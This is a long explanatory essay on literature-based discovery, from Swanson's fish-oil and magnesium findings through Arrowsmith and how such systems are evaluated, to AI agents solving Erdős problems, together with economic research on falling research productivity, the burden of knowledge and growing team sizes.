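# Whether AI can draw new knowledge from existing scientific literature, and why discovery costs more over time

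## What counts as new knowledge, and what discovery costs

Literature-based discovery uses computers to search published papers for conclusions that follow from them but that nobody has drawn. The field dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described "undiscovered public knowledge", in which one group of medical papers holds half of an argument, another group holds the other half, and nobody has read both. Early programs compared the words in article titles. Researchers now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies credit these models with proofs of open mathematical problems.

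Over roughly the same period, economists have been measuring how much research it takes to produce an advance of a given size. By many of their measures, it now takes more researchers, longer training, and larger teams. They still disagree about how far this is true, and why.

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It splits text into pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each piece that could come next. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers so that those probabilities fit the text better. To write, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, so that it can answer questions and work through long arguments. What the model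 has learned from papers is stored in its internal numbers with no record of which paper it came from, which matters when judging whether an answer is new. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent told to look for treatments for a disease might write a search query, read the twenty abstracts that come back, run a short program on the data in one of them, and use the result to choose its next search.

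### Four things a machine can do with published papers

In an invented example, Orrin's disease is a rare disorder that slowly scars the kidneys, and talvexin is an old, cheap drug for high blood pressure. A doctor who treats patients with Orrin's disease asks an agent with access to the medical literature whether anything slows the scarring.

The agent may find a 1974 report, in a Brazilian journal the doctor's library never subscribed to, that talvexin slowed the scarring in a group of patients. This is *retrieval*, because the answer was already in print and she did not know of it. Retrieval can still be hard and valuable. David Bawden, who has written on forgotten knowledge, mentions an important piece of information that turned up only in an out-of-date printed reference book, which had survived largely by chance.

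In another case, the agent misses the report but reanalyses the patient tables in a dozen published studies and finds that patients who happened to take talvexin scarred more slowly. A month later, a librarian finds the 1974 paper. The agent has made a *rediscovery*, which means it independently reached a result that someone had already published. People also rediscover results. In 1994, *Diabetes Care* published the nutrition scholar Mary Tai's method for finding the area under a curve. Readers wrote in to point out that it was the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers had used before 50 BCE. Tai replied that she had derived it independently in 1981.

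Without the 1974 report and the patient tables, an agent could still infer from two published findings that talvexin might help patients with Orrin's disease. Heart specialists have shown that talvexin lowers the amount of a certain protein in the blood, and kidney specialists have shown that the same protein speeds up the scarring in Orrin's disease. The two groups read different journals, and no paper mentions the drug and the disease together. The inference is a *recombination* because no source states the conclusion, but together the sources contain everything it rests on. Recombination can take forms other than a chain of two findings. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also lists the hidden refutation, a published fact that undermines a hypothesis without anyone having noticed, and the case where many weak pieces of evidence add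 up, as ten studies of talvexin might if each were too small to prove anything alone.

The agent might go further and propose that two years of talvexin would halve the number of Orrin's patients who need dialysis. This is a *new claim*, which reading the literature can't settle. The papers may give reasons to expect such an effect, but even together they don't contain the number, which only a trial can supply. The counterpart in mathematics is a conjecture whose proof needs an idea nobody has had yet.

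Real cases fall into much the same categories. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, an agent Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Thirteen of the answers were correct and to the point. In five of them, the agent had found a published solution, which is retrieval. In three, it had produced a solution that human checkers later found already published. The other five looked new, although one followed immediately from published results and so was a recombination.

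The team read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the three solutions it rediscovered, but they could not rule out that the underlying model had learned them during training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". A language model's apparent rediscovery may therefore be recall from its training data, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell the difference.

### New to whom

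The 1974 report is new to the doctor, though it is already part of the printed record. If no living kidney specialist has read it, it is also new to the field and could change how they all treat the disease.

Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser used the printed record to judge whether a connection was new. They explain in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that anyone can look for printed evidence that someone has thought of a connection, but there is no way to find out whether anyone ever has. So they looked mainly for pairs of literatures that did not cite each other and that no later paper had cited together.

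The standard is clear but hard to apply, because it requires proof that a result is absent from the literature. The mathematicians Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in the Erdős database means roughly that at least one professional has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The answer to one of the problems that Aletheia solved turned out to be in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had answered a question of Erdős's. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to five as they and outside experts kept searching, and they describe even the final classification as an upper bound on novelty.

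They also think it highly plausible that mathematicians found the remaining solutions years ago but thought them too minor to publish. If so, some people who work on such problems already knew the solutions, and only their publication was new. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

### Chains of reasoning in medicine and in mathematics

If A implies B and B implies C, then A always implies C. Combining existing proofs in mathematics can therefore produce a finished result, because a reader who has checked both proofs and how they connect has also checked the conclusion.

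The argument about talvexin has the same form, but its steps are much less certain. The drug lowers the protein on average, in the patients and at the doses that the heart specialists studied. The protein speeds up scarring, but the kidney specialists may have seen this only in mice. Orrin's patients may respond differently, the drop may be too small to matter, or the drug may do harm by some route that neither literature covers. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore said that they did not intend to prove a link between A and C, only to draw attention to one that might be worth investigating.

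A trial of heart drugs shows how badly such a chain can mislead. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppress the extra beats, believing they would prevent deaths. From 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief by giving patients at 27 centres either a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (figures reproduced in Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). The organisers stopped that part of the trial in April 1989.

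The philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees with the many writers on medical evidence who conclude that reasoning from mechanisms cannot stand in for a trial. In his account of the history, which Leefmann adopts, specialists had never agreed that suppressing the extra heartbeats would save lives. Even a leading proponent of the theory thought that only a minority of patients needed the treatment. Drug companies hid this weak link in the reasoning by using an expert conference and a marketing campaign to make the matter look settled. That is a fair objection to blaming mechanistic reasoning itself, but it still took a trial to show that the drugs were killing people.

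Mathematics also has a gap, though a smaller one, between a correct argument and a finished result. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a proof written in their formal language. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that this check covers only the formal statement, not whether the statement expresses the intended problem or whether somebody has already proved it. Ordinary written proofs can also fail because of a single error. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026 because one sign error had invalidated a construction that all three relied on.

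### Research productivity

Economists express the price of progress as a ratio. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define *research productivity* as the growth that research yields, divided by the research effort that goes in:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

Suppose that 100 plant breeders raise the yield of a crop by 2 per cent a year. Thirty-five years later, 400 breeders work on the crop, and the yield still rises by 2 per cent a year. Research productivity has therefore fallen by three-quarters, from 0.02 percentage points of growth per breeder to 0.005.

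The size of the fall in research productivity depends heavily on measuring output in percentages. If crop yield grows 2 per cent a year, it doubles in thirty-five years, say from 5 tonnes a hectare to 10. If the number of breeders rises from 100 to 400 over that time, productivity per breeder falls by three quarters in percentage terms. In kilograms it falls only by half, because the early breeders add 100 kilograms a hectare each year, or one kilogram each, and the later ones add 200, or half a kilogram each. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

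The number of researchers is a poor measure of effort when research also needs equipment and materials, so the same economists usually count *effective researchers*, defined as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $30 million in a year when such a worker earns $150,000 has 200 effective researchers, however many people it employs. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, though this ratio doesn't show where the extra effort went.

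### Where the effort goes

Some of the effort behind a discovery goes into *learning the field*. A newcomer to Orrin's disease needs years of study before she can tell an open question from a settled one. The economist Benjamin Jones calls the growing amount that researchers must learn the "burden of knowledge". More effort goes into *searching* for what others have already found. Sawhney and Sellke report that mathematicians have wasted much effort on Erdős problems that already had published solutions.

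*Testing* means checking a claim against what happens in the world. The heart-drug trial enrolled more than 1,700 patients, and researchers had to wait months to see who lived. Reading more papers would not have shortened that wait.

Checking whether an argument holds, answers the question asked, and is new is a separate part of the work, and it grows when machines can easily produce candidate answers. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of its answers to the 700 Erdős problems as potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and 13 correctly answered the intended problem. Feng and colleagues write that the longest and most arduous part of the project was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they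 addressed the intended problem. Older programs that link two medical concepts whenever both occur alongside a third also produce so many irrelevant connections that expert verification is essential, according to *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery* (Kim and Song, 2019).

Discovery also requires *coordinating people*, which means dividing a problem among specialists, keeping them informed of one another's results, and fitting the pieces together. AI agents have to coordinate too, though for them it takes computation. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Jiang and colleagues relay the company's account that the system ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once, which exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours.

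How much AI can reduce these expenses depends on why they have risen. Swanson and Smalheiser thought scientists cope with a growing literature by specialising. Each person reads a manageable part of it, and the connections between the parts go unnoticed. Possible connections also multiply faster than papers do. Doubling the number of topics from one thousand to two thousand raises the number of possible pairs from about half a million to about two million. If advances have become expensive mainly because nobody can read enough, a machine that reads very widely addresses the main cause. If they are expensive because trials are slow or the easy findings have already been made, the same machine mostly adds to the hypotheses waiting to be tested. The balance will differ from field to field. A mathematician may be able to publish a recombination once colleagues have checked it, while the doctor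 with the Orrin's patients still has to find the money, the volunteers and the years for her trial.

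## Joining papers that did not cite each other, 1986 to 1997

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow so much that blood almost stops flowing. In 1986, Swanson, who was not a doctor and had examined no patients, proposed that fish oil might relieve it. His evidence came from two sets of published papers.

Nutrition researchers had shown that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fat in fish oil, can make blood less viscous, and specialists in Raynaud's had reported abnormally viscous blood in their patients. Swanson found two similar links. Fish oil made platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less likely to stick together. It also reduced vascular reactivity, the readiness of blood vessels to contract. Both changes looked likely to help people with Raynaud's. In *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge*, Swanson (1990) stressed that the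 two sets of papers made arguments that fitted together, even though they did not cite each other.

Hardly anyone seems to have considered Raynaud's and fish oil together. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers that mentioned Raynaud's along with fish oil or either of its main fats, and found five. One was Swanson's 1986 paper, and none was older. Of the other four, two were also about searching text by computer, and only two were clinical studies.

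The earlier of those clinical studies partly supported Swanson. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which. The investigators used water baths, the coldest at 10 °C, and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes over six weeks.

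The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. At the six- or twelve-week visit, the investigators could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 primary patients taking fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 taking olive oil. With groups that small, different results in two or three patients could have changed the comparison. The team said they ran the trial because these fats help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. The result supports Swanson's prediction, but the team's summary does not mention him, so it does not show that his paper prompted the trial.

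Later evidence was weaker. The other clinical study Wren found, from 1994, reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a disease whose symptoms include Raynaud's. The 1989 trial had also found no benefit in patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled trials of each type of treatment, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Wren nevertheless calls the 1989 trial "proof" of Swanson's hypothesis, but a trial of 32 patients is too small to prove it.

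### The ABC model

Swanson turned the fish-oil argument into a general procedure, now known as the ABC model. In the original case, A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's. One set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, so the researcher proposes a link from A to C and looks for a way to test it.

Swanson and Smalheiser required the two literatures to be *complementary*, meaning that together they yield useful information that neither contains alone. The literatures also had to be *noninteractive*, meaning that no citations connected them. They used this absence of citations to test whether a link was new.

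The absence of articles linking two topics means little by itself. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, a paper that ill health kept him from finishing, Swanson (2011) paired 18 substances with 47 diseases, chosen mostly at random, and searched the medical literature from 1965 to 1987 for articles on each pair. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs. Most pairs have no shared literature because nobody has had a reason to study them together, so the procedure depends on finding a good argument that connects them through B.

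A researcher can begin with one end of the chain or with both. In an *open search*, she knows A but not C. For example, she might list the bodily changes that papers on fish oil report, then look for diseases that involve any of those changes. Swanson and Smalheiser searched in the opposite direction, from a disease to possible treatments, but the logic is the same. In a *closed search*, she already suspects that A affects C and looks for B terms that might explain how.

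An open search has far more possible links to consider. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the subject headings of MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers. They make more than 300 million possible pairs.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson came upon both his first discovery, the fish-oil connection, and the ABC pattern by chance, according to an explanation by Swanson and Smalheiser that Aamot (2014) relays in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*. Swanson then used the pattern to look for other cases, and in 1988 he published eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine.

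One of them involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, and they may play a part in migraine attacks. Another, looser chain involved epilepsy, which researchers had modeled in magnesium-deficient rats and others had associated with migraine. Neither chain would persuade a doctor to prescribe magnesium, but Swanson had eleven of them, and they all suggested that magnesium might help with migraine.

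A few doctors had already linked magnesium to migraine in print. In 1967, a book on the pharmacology of magnesium included six sentences claiming that an injection of magnesium glutamate could stop a migraine attack. In 1973, a German doctor named Vosgerau reported that such injections had quickly ended attacks in ten patients. Other papers cited his article only twice in the next fifteen years. The idea of treating migraine with magnesium was therefore a retrieval, and only the eleven reasons to expect it to work were recombinations.

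Swanson guessed that other researchers had ignored Vosgerau because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could affect migraine. The citations fit his guess. Vosgerau's article and two from 1985 had received two citations in total before 1988, and about 57 papers cited them over the following ten years. All but two of those papers also cited Swanson's. The 1985 articles had had little time to attract attention before 1988, but the overlap is good evidence that his analysis changed what people read.

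In 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser counted more than twelve research groups that had since reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or improvement after they took supplements. The count includes only favourable reports and combines two different findings. Migraine could cause low magnesium, in which case correcting it might not relieve the headaches. A 2018 review, *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders*, cites studies that found low levels in patients' blood, saliva and spinal fluid between attacks as well as during them. That makes it less likely that the attacks themselves cause the shortage, though it doesn't establish that supplements work.

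### Arrowsmith

Swanson had to read hundreds of papers for the magnesium analysis, and he could not have compared them all in pairs. If one literature has 2,000 papers and the other has 1,000, there are two million pairs to compare. At a minute a pair, this would take a full-time reader more than sixteen years.

Swanson and Smalheiser therefore developed Arrowsmith, a program that narrows the search by comparing words in article titles. For a closed search, the user collects all the MEDLINE titles that mention A and all those that mention C. Arrowsmith lists the words the two sets share and removes any that appear on a hand-compiled list of about 5,000 uninformative words. For each remaining word, it displays the titles from both sets that contain it. A user who followed up "viscosity" could read the fish-oil and Raynaud's titles together and judge whether they supported a link between the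 two.

For an open search, Arrowsmith starts with the titles of papers on one topic. It removes uninformative words and any word that is rarer in those titles than in MEDLINE as a whole, and the user removes others that look unsuitable. The program then collects the titles containing each remaining word and filters their words in the same way. It ranks the new terms by how many linking words connect them to the starting topic.

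By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had published or were preparing seven cases, some of which departed from the original pattern. In the third, studies showed that infused arginine, an amino acid, releases growth hormone, and that growth hormone raises the level of the substance somatomedin C. Swanson inferred that arginine taken by mouth might also raise somatomedin C. Because the studies had used infused arginine, even the first step of the chain, from oral arginine to growth hormone, needed testing.

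The indomethacin case did not meet the second condition at all. Researchers had already studied this anti-inflammatory drug in connection with Alzheimer's disease, and some evidence suggested that it protected against the disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it might also make patients' thinking worse. The method produced a warning about an existing idea, much like the hidden refutation Davies described in 1989.

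In the last case, researchers knew that several substances both promote sleep and stimulate phospholipases, a family of enzymes. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested that these enzymes might be involved in sleep. This inference is weaker than a chain from A through B to C, because one substance can have two unrelated effects.

### A second team finds the same link

For ten years, nobody else reported an experiment that confirmed, refuted or extended Swanson's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) cites Gordon and Lindsay for this claim. They published the first such study in 1996, after building their own system and using it to look again for the connection between Raynaud's and fish oil.

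Their program read abstracts and keywords as well as titles, and handled phrases as well as single words. It also measured importance differently, giving a high score to terms that were frequent in the papers under study but rare in the database as a whole. With these changes, they recovered the link to fish oil.

This partly answers the complaint that Swanson was just lucky. He found the link by chance, but Gordon and Lindsay detected a statistical trace of it in the text by other means. They knew the answer before they began, however, so their success doesn't show that someone without that knowledge would have picked fish oil from the list. This kind of replication also doesn't test whether fish oil helps patients.

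A related complaint is that a person, not a machine, made the discovery. Wren credits the fish-oil finding to the program Arrowsmith, but Jackson's *Supercomputing Detection of Swanson's Relationship Between Raynaud's Disease and Dietary Fish Oil* (2002) describes Swanson's original techniques as largely manual, and Aamot dates Arrowsmith after the magnesium work. Swanson and Smalheiser accepted that people did much of the work. They wrote that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of subject expertise, and they designed their program to assist that judgement.

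### Too many possible links

A program can propose more links than experts have time to read. Wren built a network from nearly 13 million MEDLINE records, connecting two terms whenever they occurred in the same title or abstract. It contained 112,805 terms, including diseases, drugs and genes, and each had more than 190 direct partners on average. Even an obscure term usually has at least one very common partner, such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5 per cent of the records. That partner connects the obscure term to most of the network in two steps. Most pairs of terms are therefore indirectly linked, and almost all of these indirect links are meaningless.

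Ranking by the number of shared partners, as Arrowsmith did, favours broad terms. The top of Wren's lists included "blood", "females" and "males". He tried to correct this with a score that compares how often two terms occur together with how often chance would bring them together:

score = share of records with both terms ÷ (share with A × share with B)

If A and B each appear in 10 per cent of records, 1 per cent should contain both by chance. If 3 per cent actually contain both, the score is 3. For a chain from A through B to C, Wren took the lower of the two scores, reasoning that the weaker link limits the strength of the chain, and then averaged over all the B terms.

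The new ranking brought more specific terms to the top, but it ranked Swanson's discoveries lower. Fish oil was 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's when Wren counted shared partners, and 1,512th when he used his score. Magnesium fell from 166th to 458th on the list for migraine. Most of the network's terms appear on any such list, so even fish oil was within the top 3 per cent. A doctor reading from the top would still have had to consider more than a thousand other terms before reaching fish oil, although researchers already knew about some of those connections.

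Wren didn't regard this as a failure of his method. He thought it made little sense to judge a program by whether it repeated Swanson's choices, because that assumes Swanson had found the right way to identify promising links.

### Testing on the first success

Most developers judged their programs that way. In 2002, Jackson used a supercomputer to rediscover fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. In 2015, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* still tested its system against fish oil, magnesium and indomethacin. For the fish-oil test, the program was given both the disease and the treatment and had to find the connections between them.

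Bekhuis explains that the habit lasted because clinical researchers had independently supported much of Swanson's work, and the field's only other agreed standard was expert opinion. A developer with a new hypothesis might wait years for someone to test it, whereas the answer to the fish-oil case was already known.

It is easy, though, to tune a program to find a single known answer. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, published in 2014, tested eight combinations of settings on the migraine problem, and magnesium ranked from first to fifth depending on the combination. The paper compared these results with the best ranks from two earlier systems, which were 5 and 11. A better rank for magnesium may mean that a program has improved at finding connections, or only that its settings suit magnesium.

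The test can also make a program look better than it is. Aamot describes a system called DAD that successfully linked migraine to magnesium, but the software it used to recognise medical concepts in text treated "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as magnesium. Every paper that gave a dose in milligrams could therefore count as evidence for the link.

Bekhuis suggested testing programs on other well-established findings, giving them only the papers published before a chosen date. In 2009, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt carried out what Aamot calls the first systematic quantitative evaluation, using a time-sliced test. They divided MEDLINE at a cut-off date, generated links from the older part and checked whether the paired terms appeared together in the newer part. The most precise method recovered 54 per cent of the new pairs, and about 8.8 per cent of its proposals were right. The measure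 that Gordon and Lindsay had used recovered 88 per cent of the pairs, but only 2.3 per cent of its proposals were right.

These figures are only a rough guide to how many discoveries a program might make. Two terms can appear in one abstract without reflecting a discovery, so some of the successes were not real discoveries. Some of the failures may have been good ideas that nobody had yet tested. But the evaluation included links that developers had not chosen in advance, and it showed how many false leads came with each success. Researchers would later use the same kind of test on systems based on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers.

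### Few laboratories took up the proposals

The Scientist's *Program uncovers hidden connections in the literature* reported that information scientists admired Swanson's work but biomedical researchers were slow to adopt it. The seven cases had mixed results. A dozen research groups took up the magnesium case, and the arginine paper led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial. Swanson and Smalheiser reported no laboratory or clinical tests of the last four cases by 1996, but the oldest of those cases was only two years old. Wren's search found just two clinical papers for fish oil, the most famous of the seven.

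The neglected proposals may still have been right. Bekhuis points out that a computer-generated hypothesis goes untested until an experimenter happens to find it interesting. Swanson could make the case for fish oil from a library, but testing it took DiGiacomo and colleagues 32 volunteers, thousands of capsules and 17 weeks, and their result did not settle the question. In 2009, reviewers of alternative treatments for Raynaud's were still calling for well-designed trials.

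## Larger teams and longer training, 2005 to 2019

Specialisation, which Swanson blamed for unnoticed connections, also means that a problem spanning two specialties needs two people, who have to find each other and explain what they know. In the 2000s, economists and sociologists began using databases of millions of papers and patents to measure how far research had moved from individuals to teams, and to work out why.

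### Papers and patents since the 1950s

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University published a study of 19.9 million research articles, the oldest from 1955, and 2.1 million American patents from 1975 onwards. They treated any paper or patent with more than one name as the work of a team. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 between 1975 and 2000.

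Teams also became more common in fields that need no laboratory. Social scientists wrote 17.5 per cent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000. Among mathematicians, who have a reputation for working alone, the share rose from 19 per cent to 57 per cent. The arts and humanities were the only fields where single authors still wrote more than 90 per cent of papers, and the share written by teams rose slightly there too.

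Other researchers also cited team papers more often, and the gap widened. In science and engineering, a team paper received on average 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Papers with exactly two authors also increased their citation lead over solo papers, from 1.30 times in the 1950s to 1.74 times in the 1990s, so the growing size of teams doesn't account for the widening gap. In the early years, a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to become one of the most cited, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect 1,000 citations. Team members can cite their own paper in later work, but when Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi removed self-citations, the lead shrank by only 5 to 10 per cent.

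The figures don't show that adding an author improves a paper. An ambitious project may attract both collaborators and citations, and five authors have more colleagues to tell about their work than one does. Prizes offer a check that doesn't rely on citations. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) compared Nobel Prize-winning papers with others from the same field and decade. The prize-winning papers had an average of 6.45 authors, and the others had 2.22. A few papers with very long author lists can raise such an average.

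In May 2015, *Physical Review Letters* published a 33-page paper with nine pages of text, followed by the names of its 5,154 authors. They belonged to ATLAS and CMS, two teams that run separate detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. By combining their data, the teams measured the mass of the Higgs boson to within 0.25 per cent. According to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015), both teams list every scientist involved because they see no fair way to split the credit. AIP's *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* recounts that names filled 14 of the 38 pages of the 2012 ATLAS paper reporting the particle's discovery. The length of these lists depends on how many people it takes to run a collider and on how physicists choose to share credit, so it is a poor guide to how much knowledge the result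 required.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, attributed the growth of teams to the time it takes to learn a field. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom on research productivity.) A factory can change hands in a day, but every researcher is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly. The more earlier generations have discovered, the more a newcomer has to learn to reach the edge of the field.

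She can respond by training longer, which leaves fewer years for research. She can also learn a narrower part of the field and rely on other people for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world knew how, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

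The mathematical version pictures the knowledge needed for some kind of invention as a circle. *Depth* is the amount of knowledge on the circle, and *breadth* is the share of it that one person learns. The cost of training rises with the amount learned, and a team needs enough people to cover the whole circle between them:

amount learned = breadth × depth

team size = 1 ÷ breadth, rounded up to a whole person

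Suppose that designing a battery requires knowing everything in 12 textbooks, and that a student masters one textbook a year for six years. She covers half the field, so two people can design a battery together. A generation later, the field has doubled to 24 textbooks. If training still lasts six years, each student covers only a quarter of the field, and a battery needs four designers. If training lengthens to nine years, each covers three-eighths, and three people are enough. Keeping the team at two would take 12 years of training, and each designer would start work six years later than her predecessors.

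Jones assumes that forming and running a team takes no time or resources. In his model, four narrow designers still produce less per person than two broad ones, because he also assumes that people who know less of the field have fewer facts and methods to combine, and so have useful ideas less often. The model therefore links the burden of knowledge to falling output per researcher as well as to the growth of teams.

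The model's least obvious prediction is that people train for the same length of time in every field, even when some fields have more to learn. People choose their field, and they avoid one that demands more learning unless it has fewer competitors to compensate. Newcomers therefore spread out until every field offers the same lifetime income, at which point they are willing to invest the same amount of education in each. People in fields with more to learn adjust by specialising more and working in larger teams.

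Over time, by contrast, training lengthens everywhere in the model, because growing markets make inventions more valuable and education more worthwhile. People also specialize more narrowly if knowledge accumulates faster than training lengthens.

### What the patents showed

Jones tested these ideas on American patents. He measured depth by counting the earlier patents that each patent cited, the patents that those cited, and so on back to 1975. He measured specialisation by checking whether an inventor's next patent fell into a different technical class. He used only people who had patented alone, because a specialist who joins a varied set of teams can appear to change fields while doing the same job in each.

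Patent records don't include inventors' dates of birth, so Jones wrote a program that looked up their names and postcodes on a public website, AnyBirthday.com. It found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 people he could search for. He used inventors' age at first patent as a sign of when their training had ended.

| Measure | Change over time | Deeper areas compared with shallower ones |
|---|---|---|
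| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | More inventors |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different class | Fell by about 6 per cent a decade, 1975 to 1993 | Lower chance |
| Age at first patent | Rose by about 0.66 years a decade, 1985 to 1999 | Almost no difference |

Team size rose in all 36 technical categories that Jones examined, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34 of them. Categories differed much as the model predicts. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents averaged 1.41, but the average age at first patent was nearly the same, at 29.9 for drugs and 29.5 for amusement devices.

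The evidence on age is the weakest of the three. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade, or about eleven months over the whole period, and the year of first patent explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in age. To make sure he was seeing first patents, Jones looked only at people who started between 25 and 35, so he could have missed part of a larger increase. To compare categories, he used ages 23 to 33. Every category's average has to fall within that ten-year window, so the categories may look more alike than they are. He got similar results with other windows, but those were narrow too.

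Jones's sample of inventors was also unusual. Patents listed an inventor's postcode only if the inventor had not yet signed over the rights, so the people whose ages he could find were mostly those who had worked independently at some point. They made up about 7.5 per cent of American inventors. Jones found similar age trends after allowing for who owned the patent.

In earlier work, Jones found that Nobel laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years per century, and their age at the prize-winning achievement by nearly six. Doctorates also lengthened in all major fields between 1967 and 1986.

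Jones changed how he presented the theory between versions. The working paper, Jones (2005), describes the results as tests of six predictions. The 2008 version, which the *Review of Economic Studies* printed in January 2009, opens with six facts and builds a model that produces them all. Jones calls the similar ages across fields surprising, and says they point to a more nuanced mechanism than the informal theory. A model that explains a surprising result is useful, but the result supports it less than a successful prediction about new data would.

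### Other reasons for larger teams

The share of mathematics papers written jointly tripled, and the main reason can't be that research equipment has become more expensive and takes more people to run. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found that teams in mathematics, economics and sociology grew nearly as fast as teams in the laboratory sciences. They also considered whether scientists collaborate more just because there are more scientists, and found that teamwork grew almost as quickly in fields where the number of researchers had grown slowly.

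Some of the growth in team size may come from looser authorship customs. A laboratory head who would once have thanked an assistant in a footnote may now list her as an author. Looser customs probably lengthen author lists in particle physics and medicine. They are less likely to explain the growth of patent teams, because the law decides who counts as an inventor, and they can't explain why solo inventors became less likely to change fields.

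Cheaper communication is a more serious rival explanation for larger teams. *Multi-university research teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) examined 4.2 million papers from three decades and found that collaborations between universities had grown faster than any other kind of authorship, as one would expect if telephones, flights and e-mail had made distant colleagues easier to work with. Cheaper communication might also cause specialisation, since someone who can easily consult an expert has less reason to become one.

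It does not explain why people trained for longer, because someone who can call on experts should need less education. Nor does it easily explain Jones's finding that, among patents filed in the same year, those that built on a larger number of earlier patents had more inventors, although everyone filing that year had access to the same telephones. Jones also checked whether large teams simply cite more, which would make their patents appear to build on more earlier ones, and found that they cited slightly less.

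Funding and organisation are harder to rule out. Grant-giving bodies may favour collaborations, and companies may prefer to organise research in groups. Jones found larger teams under all seven types of patent ownership, including companies, governments and individuals, so no single funder's rules can have caused the whole trend. But the trend was much stronger in some types than in others. The average patent gained about 0.39 inventors a decade among American organisations outside government, but only 0.05 among patents that the inventors still owned themselves.

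If growing knowledge were the only cause of larger teams, independent inventors should have needed more collaborators too. They may choose problems that one person can still handle, and organisations may also build teams for their own reasons. The difference also matters for the age data, which come mainly from people who had patented independently. Team size rose in that group, but more slowly than among inventors as a whole.

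Longer training could also have institutional causes. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra resources they receive. A shortage of permanent jobs could also keep young scientists in temporary posts, even if they don't need to know more than their predecessors did.

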